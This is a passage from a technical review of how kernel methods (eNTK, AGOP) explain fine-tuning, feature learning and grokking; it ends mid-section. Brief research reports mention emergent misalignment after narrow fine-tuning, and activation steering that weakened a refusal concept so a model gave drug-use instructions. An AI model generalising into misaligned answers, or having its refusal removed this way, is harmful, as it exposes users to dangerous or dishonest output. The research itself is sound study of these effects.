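A kernel could also be useful for predicting which tasks a network will learn easily, even if it can't predict the final accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, studied this with a quantity called alignment. For a task that gives each input a label $y(x)$ of +1 or −1, the alignment is the average over pairs of inputs

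$$\alpha(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[y(x)\,K(x,x')\,y(x')\big]$$

Alignment is high when pairs with the same label have larger kernel values than pairs with opposite labels. In the first section's network of squares, the input A = (1, 0) has a kernel value of 1 with itself, C = (−2, 0) has 16 with itself, and the two have 4 with each other. The alignment is 6.25 if A and C have the same label and 2.25 if they have opposite labels. The network can give them outputs of the same sign but not of opposite signs, because C's output is always four times A's.

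In their main experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs with the signs of an eigenvector of the initial kernel. Eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues have lower alignment with the kernel and should be harder to learn. Accuracy fell as the eigenvalues shrank, both for the networks and for their linear approximations, and a ResNet18 took longer to fit the harder tasks. But the linear approximations were considerably more accurate than the networks. On another set of tasks, where a flat boundary separated the two classes, convolutional networks did better than their approximations. In both cases the kernel ranked the tasks correctly but did not predict how accurate the network would be.

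Training mainly increased the kernel's alignment with the labels the network was learning. After a network had learned labels from the 500th eigenvector, its kernel's alignment with those labels had grown much more than with any other eigenvector. This sped up learning but didn't always improve accuracy on new data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the 400th eigenvector and used its final kernel for a linear model, the model fitted the training data faster than one with the initial kernel but had much lower test accuracy. On a more natural task, splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

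A researcher who uses the eNTK to study mechanisms may therefore see a high kernel value at trained weights partly because two inputs share a training label. Training can produce that similarity even when people would recognise no pattern in the labels.

### Kernel behaviour in fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the hypothesis on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained on 16 or 64 examples per label, with five random training sets for each size. The kernel should do better with small training sets, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had found that a network's weights move less when it fits them, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

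Malladi and colleagues say that training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties. Linearisation means that the output changes by about as much as the parameter gradient and the weight change predict. Fixed features means that the parameter gradients stay approximately the same throughout. They turned these properties into practical criteria:

- Kernel regression solves the task if it reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning.
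- Linearisation holds if the linear approximation, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning achieves.
- Fixed features holds if the average element-wise distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The last threshold appears loose. They describe the distance as relative, so a typical kernel value could almost triple, a relative change just under 2, and still pass. The linearisation test also uses the weight change that fine-tuning produced, so passing it doesn't show that kernel values alone would have been enough to predict the outcome.

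Kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives average test accuracy, in percent, for six tasks with plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per label | Kernel, 16 per label | Fine-tuning, 64 per label | Kernel, 64 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
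| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| MPQA (opinion in short phrases) | 83.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Kernel regression came closer to matching fine-tuning when the task was posed as a prompt. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the model reads a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and its scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank serve as the outputs. The alternative is to attach a new classifier to the model and train the two together. Without a prompt, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was 3 points with a prompt.

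Malladi and colleagues explain this by comparing the task with the model's original training. A good prompt turns classification into filling in a blank, which the model can already do, so fine-tuning needs only a small change. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the pretrained network with its prompt already solves the task perfectly. A new classifier doesn't satisfy this condition because it starts with large errors at any width.

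They use the same idea to explain the failures. The TREC prompt only added a blank and a colon before the question, which gave the model little indication of what to do. For SNLI, inserting "Maybe" between two sentences often produced ungrammatical text. These explanations are plausible but came after the results, and some of the data fit them poorly. The kernel couldn't solve SNLI, where the pretrained model was already well above chance, but it could solve RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance.

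Kernel regression can also do well on a task where fine-tuning doesn't follow the kernel. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news article, it did nearly as well as fine-tuning with Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, but the fine-tuning didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the best-performing learning rate was too large for kernel behaviour.

### The optimiser changes the kernel

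Adam also changes which kernel is correct. Early in training with a small learning rate, it moves every weight by about the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues show that the effect of training on $x'$ then depends on

$$K_{\mathrm{sign}}(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_w f(x')\big)$$

The difference can be large. Suppose the training input has parameter gradient (10, 0.1) and a second input has (0, 10). A step of plain gradient descent moves the second output about 1% as far as the first, because it barely changes the only weight that affects the second output. A sign-based step changes both weights by the same amount, so the second output moves 99% as far as the first. The inputs would look almost unrelated under the ordinary eNTK, although a step of Adam on the first would strongly affect the second.

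In the experiments, the ordinary and sign-based kernels usually gave similar accuracy with their respective optimisers, but they could still differ greatly for individual pairs of inputs. The sign-based formula also applies only to early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work that found no kernel could describe Adam in general when batches are large.

LoRA adds pairs of small matrices to the network. In each pair, one matrix starts at random values and the other at zero, so the gradient for the second is initially a random projection of the full gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that this leaves the kernel approximately unchanged if the matrices are large enough. Their result supports using LoRA gradients to save memory at the start of fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover gradients taken after the LoRA weights have been trained.

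### From kernel values to probabilities

A language model's behaviour depends on the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, while the kernel describes changes in the logits. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate the effect of one training step into three factors. If the step uses input $x'$ with target $y'$, the log-probabilities at another input $x$ change by

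$$\Delta\log\pi(x) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x)\,K(x,x')\,\mathcal{G}(x',y')$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which for ordinary training equals the predicted probabilities minus the target. $K(x,x')$ is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of logits, one from each input. The matrix $\mathcal{A}(x) = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x)^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by $\pi(x)$.

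Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a training step raises the first answer's logit at $x$ by 0.05 and lowers the second's by 0.05. If the model gave each answer a probability of 0.5 before the step, their log-probabilities change by +0.05 and −0.05. If it gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the changes are +0.01 and −0.09. The same kernel values can therefore produce different changes in behaviour, depending on how confident the model already was.

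The formula describes only one training step. To explain a whole run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that a training example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable, even if the kernel changes. They checked this on handwritten digits by computing the kernel directly for 200 images during 1,000 epochs of training. After roughly the first 30 epochs, the size of the kernel still changed considerably, but the ranking of the digits by their influence on one another was fairly stable. A stable ranking can help predict which outputs will change most, but not by how much.

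Kernel values between fours and nines were large, and training on a four raised the probability of the label 4 for images of nines. After many epochs, the network assigned the label 9 a higher probability than most other wrong labels for images of fours.

### How effects spread between prompts

Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts and responses. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared several other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and random words. They measured the log-probability of each response every 25 updates. A language model's probability for a word depends on the words before it, so the kernel here compares whole prompt–response pairs.

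Training on the correct response initially also raised the probability of its paraphrases, even though the model was never trained on them. Their probability fell later, when the training errors had become smaller and the remaining effect was mostly competition for probability. The probability of shuffled versions of the correct response fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland attribute the difference to larger kernel values between pieces of ordinary English.

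The result most relevant to transfer is that the probability of a training answer also rose after prompts it was never paired with in training, and kept rising throughout training. Answers from the test set serve as a control because they are the same kind of text but the model never trained on them. Their probability rose slightly and then fell. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sustained rise explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning, where a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

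These experiments don't independently test the kernel. Computing it for the language models would have been too expensive, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\log\pi\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathcal{A}\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathcal{G}\rVert^2} \le \eta^2\lVert K\rVert^2$$

This infers the kernel from the changes it was supposed to predict. The results fit the decomposition, but another account of similarity between responses might also fit them. An independent test would compute the kernel values before training and compare them with the later changes.

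Some changes in behaviour also have little to do with similarity between inputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, each logit has its own weight, and a training step with learning rate 1 pushes down the third response. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second response loses more than half its probability although the step did not target it, and the response that was already most likely gains what the other two lose.

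Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. During eight epochs of DPO, the log-probabilities of almost all the responses they tracked fell, even those of the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the text formed from the model's most likely next words rose from −113 to −63. They reduced the effect by first training the model on both the preferred and rejected responses, which made the rejected ones more likely before DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard method in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This is good evidence that the decomposition is useful in practice, though the benefit comes mainly from how probabilities respond to a push and not from kernel similarity.

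Later work has extended the framework. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, and considers only the first token of each response to keep the analysis manageable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates new training responses at every iteration. Predicting a full run is harder there because each update changes the data for the next one. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that studies of individual gradient updates miss the cumulative change in a model, so it instead tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout training.

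### Does fine-tuning in one context carry over to another?

A developer who fine-tunes a model under one system prompt wants to know whether the new behaviour will appear under others. In principle, the kernel could be used to predict this before training. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured gradient similarity between contexts and then tested whether it predicted how fine-tuned behaviour transferred between them. The studies below either measure gradients without testing transfer or predict transfer without using gradients.

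*GradientSpace* (2025) compares the similarity of sentences' embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture meaning, with the similarity of their LoRA gradients on 500 pairs of sentences with Llama 2-7B. The two correlated poorly, so embedding similarity is a poor substitute for gradient similarity, but the experiment doesn't show which better predicts the results of fine-tuning.

Studies have already had some success using activations to predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the model's answers for evil content from 0 to 100. Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher, and this correlation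 was strong in all twelve settings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that a prompt's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards.

These predictions cover a whole training run and need no gradients. Any test of whether the eNTK predicts transfer should therefore include activation distance as a baseline. In both studies the prompts differed in subject matter, which activations usually represent well. It is less clear how well activation distance would predict transfer when two prompts have almost the same text but the model should use that text differently.

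In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours and 15 training contexts. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. Changing the default persona should therefore have broader effects than changing a local one. They report that generalisation was narrower when the training context's persona was more similar to the default one, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. This is the opposite of what one would expect if similar contexts simply shared the effects of training, so a high similarity score between two contexts may not be enough to predict transfer.

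A model can often draw conclusions from a new fact in its prompt that it doesn't draw after fine-tuning on that fact. For example, a model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" may fail to answer questions that require "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. The kernel describes only what gradient training transfers, so two questions can have a low kernel value even if the model would connect them when the fact was in its prompt.

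That limitation depends on the model's current weights. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, trained models so that later gradient updates on new information would have the same effect as putting it in the prompt. This recovered some, and occasionally all, of the advantage of prompting, and improved results on reversal tasks. After this training, a model could answer some questions about a passage following a single gradient update on it.

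## Do the kernels recover features that are known independently?

Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks solve their tasks, which allows a more direct test of the eNTK. If the eNTK's leading eigenvectors track learned features, they should match the features researchers have already found by other means. Lin makes this comparison for two networks that add numbers. The May 2026 version of the study also includes a pretrained language model, where the known features concern grammar.

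The small networks' task is modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, 20 + 15 is 6 modulo 29.

### Two blocks of eigenvectors

Lin's simplest network takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 28, and encodes each by setting one of 29 entries to 1. It has 512 hidden neurons that square their inputs, no biases, and one output for each possible answer:

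$$f(x) = W_2\,(W_1x)^2$$

Lin trained the network on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but no test pairs. Between epochs 75 and 100, its test accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Earlier research had established how such a network adds. The input weights turn each number into waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$, where $k$ is the frequency. Squaring the sum of two waves produces waves in the sum and the difference of the numbers:

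$$(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)^2 = \cos^2\alpha+\cos^2\beta+\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

The output weights combine the neurons so that the waves in $a+b$ reinforce each other at the correct answer and nearly everything else cancels. The known features therefore fall into four families, the waves in $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Each family has 28 dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies.

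The per-class eNTK of the trained network, averaged over the answers, had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. Since 56 is twice 28, each block is the right size to hold two families. To check which ones, Lin measured the overlap between a block with orthonormal eigenvectors $u_i$ and a family with orthonormal basis $w_j$:

$$\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The overlap is 28 if the block contains the whole family. For 56 random vectors over 841 pairs, it would average 56 × 28 / 841, or about 1.9. The block with the larger eigenvalues, which we can call the single-number block, had an overlap of 27.54 with the waves in $a$ and also matched the waves in $b$. The other block, the sum-and-difference block, had an overlap of 26.53 with the sum waves and also matched the difference waves. With moduli of 19, 23 and 31, the spectrum again had two blocks of the expected sizes.

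These results apply to whole blocks of eigenvectors. When several eigenvalues are almost equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors gives another set of vectors that are nearly eigenvectors, so a single eigenvector from a block need not resemble a single wave. An earlier version of the study recovered the separate waves by sorting directions according to how smoothly they varied with $a$, $b$, $a+b$ or $a-b$, but this requires knowing which families to look for.

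### Why one block exists before training

The single-number block was already present at initialisation. Lin attributes this to the factor $x\cdot x'$ in the formula for the input weights' contribution to the kernel. With this encoding, the factor counts the positions where two pairs have the same number.

For a very wide network with independent random weights, averaging over the weights gives the rest of the kernel. The input weights contribute a multiple of $(x\cdot x')^2$, and the output weights contribute another multiple of it plus a constant. Apart from the constant and the overall scale, the kernel is therefore 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number, and 0 for all other pairs.

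Now take any function $h(a)$ that averages to zero over the 29 values of $a$. To multiply it by this kernel at the pair $(a,b)$, we add up three contributions:

- The pair itself contributes $4h(a)$.
- The 28 other pairs with the same $a$ contribute $28h(a)$.
- The 28 other pairs with the same $b$ contribute $-h(a)$, because $h$ sums to zero.

The total is $31h(a)$, so $h$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 31. The same holds for functions of $b$, which gives 28 + 28 = 56 eigenvectors with this eigenvalue. The constant function has a larger eigenvalue, and the remaining 784 directions all have eigenvalue 2. The block of 56 and the drop after it therefore follow from the architecture and the way the numbers are encoded. They do not depend on the labels, so a network about to be trained on multiplication or random answers would start with the same block.

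Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialisation. But with all 14 frequencies, the waves in $a$ span every function of $a$ that averages to zero, including one that singles out $a = 7$. The block therefore shows only that the kernel favours functions of a single number, not that it favours waves over other ways of describing those functions.

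The presence of the single-number block is not evidence that the network learned anything, even though the block had a sharp edge, the expected size and an almost perfect match with features the network uses.

### What training adds

The sum-and-difference block does depend on training. Its overlap with the sum waves was small at initialisation and rose smoothly until about the end of the jump in test accuracy, rising fastest around the start of the jump. So the kernel was already changing while test accuracy was still zero.

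The overlap of 26.53 with the sum waves could simply reflect the labels, in which case it is little evidence of how the network computes them. The labels are functions of $a+b$, and by the same argument as before, the sum waves span every function of $a+b$ modulo 29 that averages to zero. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had found that training raises the kernel's alignment with whatever labels the network learns.

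The difference waves are better evidence because the correct answer doesn't depend on $a-b$. They appear as a by-product of squaring and cancel before the output. We wouldn't expect a kernel that reflected only the inputs and labels to emphasise them, so their presence reflects an intermediate step in the network's computation.

However, the eNTK may not be necessary to find the difference waves. The output weights contribute the inner product of the hidden activations to the kernel, as the last weight matrix does in any network, so comparing the hidden activations directly would show the difference waves too.

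Earlier versions of Lin's study also tested a network with superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has hidden neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. The network had to reconstruct 50 input features from a smaller hidden layer. The eigenvalue spectrum of its flattened eNTK dropped after about the number of features the network could reconstruct, and again after 50. After a rescaling to account for the features' unequal importance in the loss, the eigenvectors also matched individual features. The second drop is less informative than the first because 50 was also the number of input entries, while the number of reconstructed features depends on what the network learned.

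### A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

A one-layer transformer is a harder test of whether the kernel reflects learning. It too solves modular addition with waves, but it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. Most frequencies are interchangeable in the dataset, so neither the dataset nor the labels can determine which ones the network will use.

Lin trained such a transformer on half of the pairs modulo 29. In the run described in the main results, the network used frequencies 1 and 12. The table shows how much each layer's kernel overlaps with two families of waves, one in the individual numbers, combined as $\cos(\omega a)+\cos(\omega b)$ and the corresponding sines, and one in their sum. Each family has a cosine and a sine for each frequency, so it has four dimensions and a perfect overlap is 4.

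| Weights and eigenvectors | Individual numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output), top 5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| Hidden layer's input matrix, top 5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| Hidden layer's output matrix, top 5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Hidden layer's output matrix, next 4 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Final matrix, top 5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Final matrix, next 4 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The high overlaps show that the kernels recovered the frequencies this particular network had learned. The overlaps also fit the known order of the computation, in which the network encodes the individual numbers before combining them.

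However, the sum waves appear only in the kernels of the last two matrices. The final matrix's kernel only compares activations, and so does the kernel of the hidden layer's output matrix, apart from a constant for each answer. Neither contains a backpropagated signal that varies between inputs. These results therefore support comparing activations at the right layer as much as they support the eNTK.

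Four more runs gave weaker overlaps. One of them also used two frequencies and reached 100% test accuracy. Its final matrix still had overlaps of 3.94 out of 4, but its hidden layer's output matrix had overlaps of only 2.92 with the individual numbers and 2.70 with the sum. Another run used four frequencies and had reached only 67% test accuracy when training stopped. Its final matrix had an overlap of 4.36 out of 8 with the sum. Lin concludes that the pattern is robust. It is consistent across runs for the leading eigenvectors of most layers, but less consistent for the later eigenvectors.

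Lin also had to know the number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to include. Lin used five, one more than the family's four dimensions, and suggests that the extra eigenvector is a constant or something similar. An earlier version reports that sharp drops in the spectrum did not appear consistently across seeds, so the spectrum alone would not always show how many eigenvectors to include.

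### Grammar in a language model

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model uses, so Lin tested Gemma-3-270M against grammatical categories, which linguists define without reference to any network. The inputs were 1,024 windows of text from TinyStories, a collection of short stories for children. Lin gave each window labels based on the word that followed it in the story. For example, a window ending in "Lily started to" counted as a verb window if the next word was "make".

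Lin built a balanced sample from eight parts of speech and also used six other categories, such as plural, past tense and third person. Software assigned the labels for these six automatically. Lin kept a label only if it covered at least about 30 windows and 12 different words and didn't nearly duplicate another label.

Lin used Lanczos iteration to compute the leading eigenvectors for each layer, then scored the windows with each eigenvector. Lin evaluated these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen window with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each feature, Lin reported the best eigenvector and compared it with the best of the same number of candidates from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most.

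The eNTK's best eigenvector for nouns scored 0.994, compared with 0.964 for PCA. The eNTK also scored higher on every other feature except third person. Lin then repeated the experiment with three other samples of windows. The table gives the eNTK's score followed by PCA's for five of the features.

| Next word | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.969; 0.930 | 0.966; 0.905 | 0.959; 0.896 |
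| Past tense | 0.980; 0.960 | 0.987; 0.965 | 0.973; 0.947 |
| Pronoun | 0.862; 0.776 | 0.796; 0.741 | 0.821; 0.785 |
| Punctuation | 0.890; 0.890 | 0.852; 0.861 | 0.843; 0.859 |
| Third person | 0.798; 0.762 | 0.759; 0.784 | 0.826; 0.821 |

Across these three samples, PCA did better than the eNTK in 5 of 41 comparisons. The eNTK's general advantage was repeatable, but the features on which PCA did better depended on the sample.

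Reporting the best of many eigenvectors inflates the scores. If 128 of the 1,024 windows have a feature, the best of 1,000 unrelated scores would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.59. For a feature in only 30 windows, it would reach about 0.68. Selection therefore can't explain a score of 0.994, and PCA benefited from the same selection. But when two methods differ by 0.01 or less, the difference may just be chance. Choosing the best eigenvector also requires the grammatical labels, so the method finds candidate features without supervision but needs labels to identify what they mean.

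To show how to interpret eigenvectors without labels, Lin lists the 20 windows that score highest on each of a few eigenvectors. For the noun eigenvector from layer 15, the next word is a noun in 19 windows and a proper noun in the other. But 14 of the 20 windows end in "the", three end in "her" and two end in a possessive such as "bunny's". The eigenvector might represent the word the model has just read as much as the kind of word that comes next. The kernel could easily produce this pattern, because one of its factors compares activations, which are likely to be similar for windows with the same last word. Windows in which "the" comes before an adjective would help separate the two explanations.

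PCA is also a fairly weak baseline, because a direction in which activations vary a lot need not affect the model's output much. Interpretability researchers more often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Beating sparse autoencoders would be stronger evidence, as would getting the same result in a bigger model, since Gemma-3-270M is tiny by current standards.

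Lin describes the findings as correlational, not causal. An eigenvector could match nouns because the model uses a noun feature, or because noun windows share some other property that affects the gradients. A causal test would have to change the model. Each eigenvector $v$ corresponds to a direction in weight space, $J^\top v$, where the rows of $J$ are the parameter gradients. A researcher could move the weights along that direction and check whether predictions change specifically for nouns. The kernel already predicts which outputs a small move would affect, so an informative test would use larger moves and new windows.

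### Grokking with the average gradient outer product

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues ran a similar test of the AGOP in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024; ICML 2025). They trained recursive feature machines (RFMs), which reweight their inputs by the AGOP, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61.

The RFM fitted its training data exactly in every round, so its training loss was always zero. Test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight rounds, and test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy then rose rapidly to 100%. Only the reweighting matrix changed between rounds, so the improvement had to come from the features. An RFM is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent, so grokking requires neither.

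For addition and subtraction, the pattern in this matrix was visible to the eye. The matrix has a row and a column for each of the 122 input entries, and one of its blocks relates the 61 entries for the first number to the 61 for the second. At the end of training, this block was circulant, meaning that each row was the previous row shifted one place to the right. With three numbers instead of 61, such a block might be

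$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of a circulant matrix depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. Mallinar and colleagues treat a related pattern, in which each entry depends on the sum of those numbers, as equivalent. Every circulant matrix has Fourier waves as its eigenvectors, which connects these features to the waves in Lin's networks.

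Unlike the pattern in Lin's single-number block, this one can't come from the dataset's symmetry alone. If the RFM trained on all 3,721 pairs, shifting every first number by the same amount would only relabel the answers, and so would shifting every second number. Neither shift would change the AGOP, which is summed over all the answers, so every entry in the block would be equal. The uneven circulant pattern must therefore come from fitting an incomplete set of pairs.

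For multiplication and division, the matrix looked unstructured until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns, which revealed the circulant pattern. They sorted the numbers by exponent, because every number from 1 to 60 is a power of 2 modulo 61 and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. Someone who didn't know to reorder the matrix this way could have missed the feature.

They used two measures to follow the features during training. Circulant deviation measures how much the matrix entries vary along the diagonals that should be constant, and AGOP alignment is the cosine between the current matrix and the final one. Both improved steadily in the early rounds, while test accuracy and test loss did not. However, a developer could not have used either measure to predict that a new ability was about to appear, because circulant deviation requires knowing in advance which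 diagonals should be constant, and AGOP alignment requires a finished model to compare with.

Neural networks trained on the same tasks developed the same pattern. The correlation between the first layer's $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division.

Mallinar and colleagues also intervened on the features, which is stronger evidence than a match between matrices. They transformed the inputs with random circulant blocks and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which learns no features, on the result. This kernel generalised better than an RFM that had to learn the pattern. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but failed to reach it within 3,000 epochs on the original ones. A circulant pattern is therefore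 enough to make the task easy, whatever its entries.

In another experiment, penalising the sum of the AGOP's diagonal entries during training led to grokking in cases where a network without any penalty failed to generalise. Weight decay had the same effect, as expected if the weights and the AGOP are closely related.

Their theory explains why circulant features help. Waves turn addition into multiplication:

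$$e^{-2\pi i ka/p}\cdot e^{-2\pi i kb/p} = e^{-2\pi i k(a+b)/p}$$

One can therefore add two numbers modulo $p$ by converting both to waves, multiplying the waves at each frequency and converting the result back. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features carries out the corresponding procedure for subtraction. In the proof, the machine has every possible pair and a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer, whereas an RFM learns one matrix from some of the pairs. The proof therefore shows that circulant features can support this algorithm, but not that the trained RFM uses it.

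### Detecting and steering concepts

The AGOP has also had a practical use in language models with billions of weights. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use it to find a direction in a model's activations for a concept that the researcher chooses in advance, such as harmfulness or Shakespearean English. The procedure needs as few as 64 labelled prompts:

1. Label each prompt 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
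2. At each layer, record the activations at the last position of every prompt.
3. Train an RFM to predict the labels from those activations.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP as the layer's concept vector.

To detect the concept in new text, they project the activations onto the concept vectors and use another predictor to combine the results from all layers. They sometimes use several eigenvectors per layer, because a concept may depend on more than one direction.

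This AGOP comes from a separate predictor, or probe, not from the language model's own output. It shows which directions in the activations carry information about the concept. Successful detection doesn't show that the rest of the model uses this information.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B. The general HaluEval test uses directions learned from question answering, so it measures how well they transfer. In HaluEval-Wild, the task is to classify prompts into six categories that tend to cause hallucinations.

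| Probe | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |

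On the HaluEval questions, all of these probes far outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 65.2% when asked to judge the text directly. The RFM's advantage over simpler probes was mostly small. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, its lead over linear regression was well within the reported variation between data splits, and HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test examples. The clearest difference was on the general HaluEval test, where the best single layer scored 82.0% with an RFM and 71.0% with logistic regression.

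Small differences are unsurprising if most concepts correspond roughly to a single direction. A linear probe's AGOP picks out only one direction, the direction of its weights. The RFM can do better only when the concept depends nonlinearly on the activations.

Steering tests the concept vectors by intervention. At every layer and position, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of the concept vector $c$ to the activations:

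$$a \leftarrow a + \varepsilon c$$

The coefficient $\varepsilon$, chosen separately for each concept and model, sets the strength and direction of the push. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so two later steering papers, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), choose the sign that makes it correlate positively with the labels. Both treat the AGOP as one of several ways to find a vector, including simpler ones such as subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

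Steering towards a concept changed the style or content of the model's answers. Beaglehole and colleagues also combined concepts by adding their vectors, for example to make a model answer dishonestly in verse. They report that their method steered some concepts that earlier methods based on contrasting prompts failed to steer.

The version published in *Science* in February 2026 covered many more concepts. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the team steered open models such as Llama and DeepSeek with 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and applying a concept vector required fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Steering improved the translation of code from Python to C++. Weakening the concept of refusal made a model give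 instructions for using cocaine. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

These experiments show that the concept vectors affect behaviour, which has not yet been shown for Lin's eigenvectors. They don't show that the model uses the same directions when nobody is steering it. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed". The results are consistent with that, but strong enough steering could also change behaviour by creating a pattern of activations that never occurs in normal use. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove the direction from the activations on ordinary prompts and check whether the related behaviour disappears.

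The basic method also adds the same vector to every prompt. UC San Diego says the team's next steps include adapting the steering to specific inputs.

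## What do the kernels miss when behaviour depends on context?

A function of two features and a context variable is enough to show the main problems. We call it the switch network:

$$f(x_1,x_2,c) = (1-c)\,w_1x_1 + c\,w_2x_2$$

The context $c$ is 0 or 1 and selects which feature determines the output. With both weights equal to 1, the output is $x_1$ in context 0 and $x_2$ in context 1. Suppose the two contexts occur equally often, and the features have mean zero and variance 1 and are independent of each other and of the context.

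### Averaging over contexts

With the coordinates in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $c$, the input gradient of the switch network is

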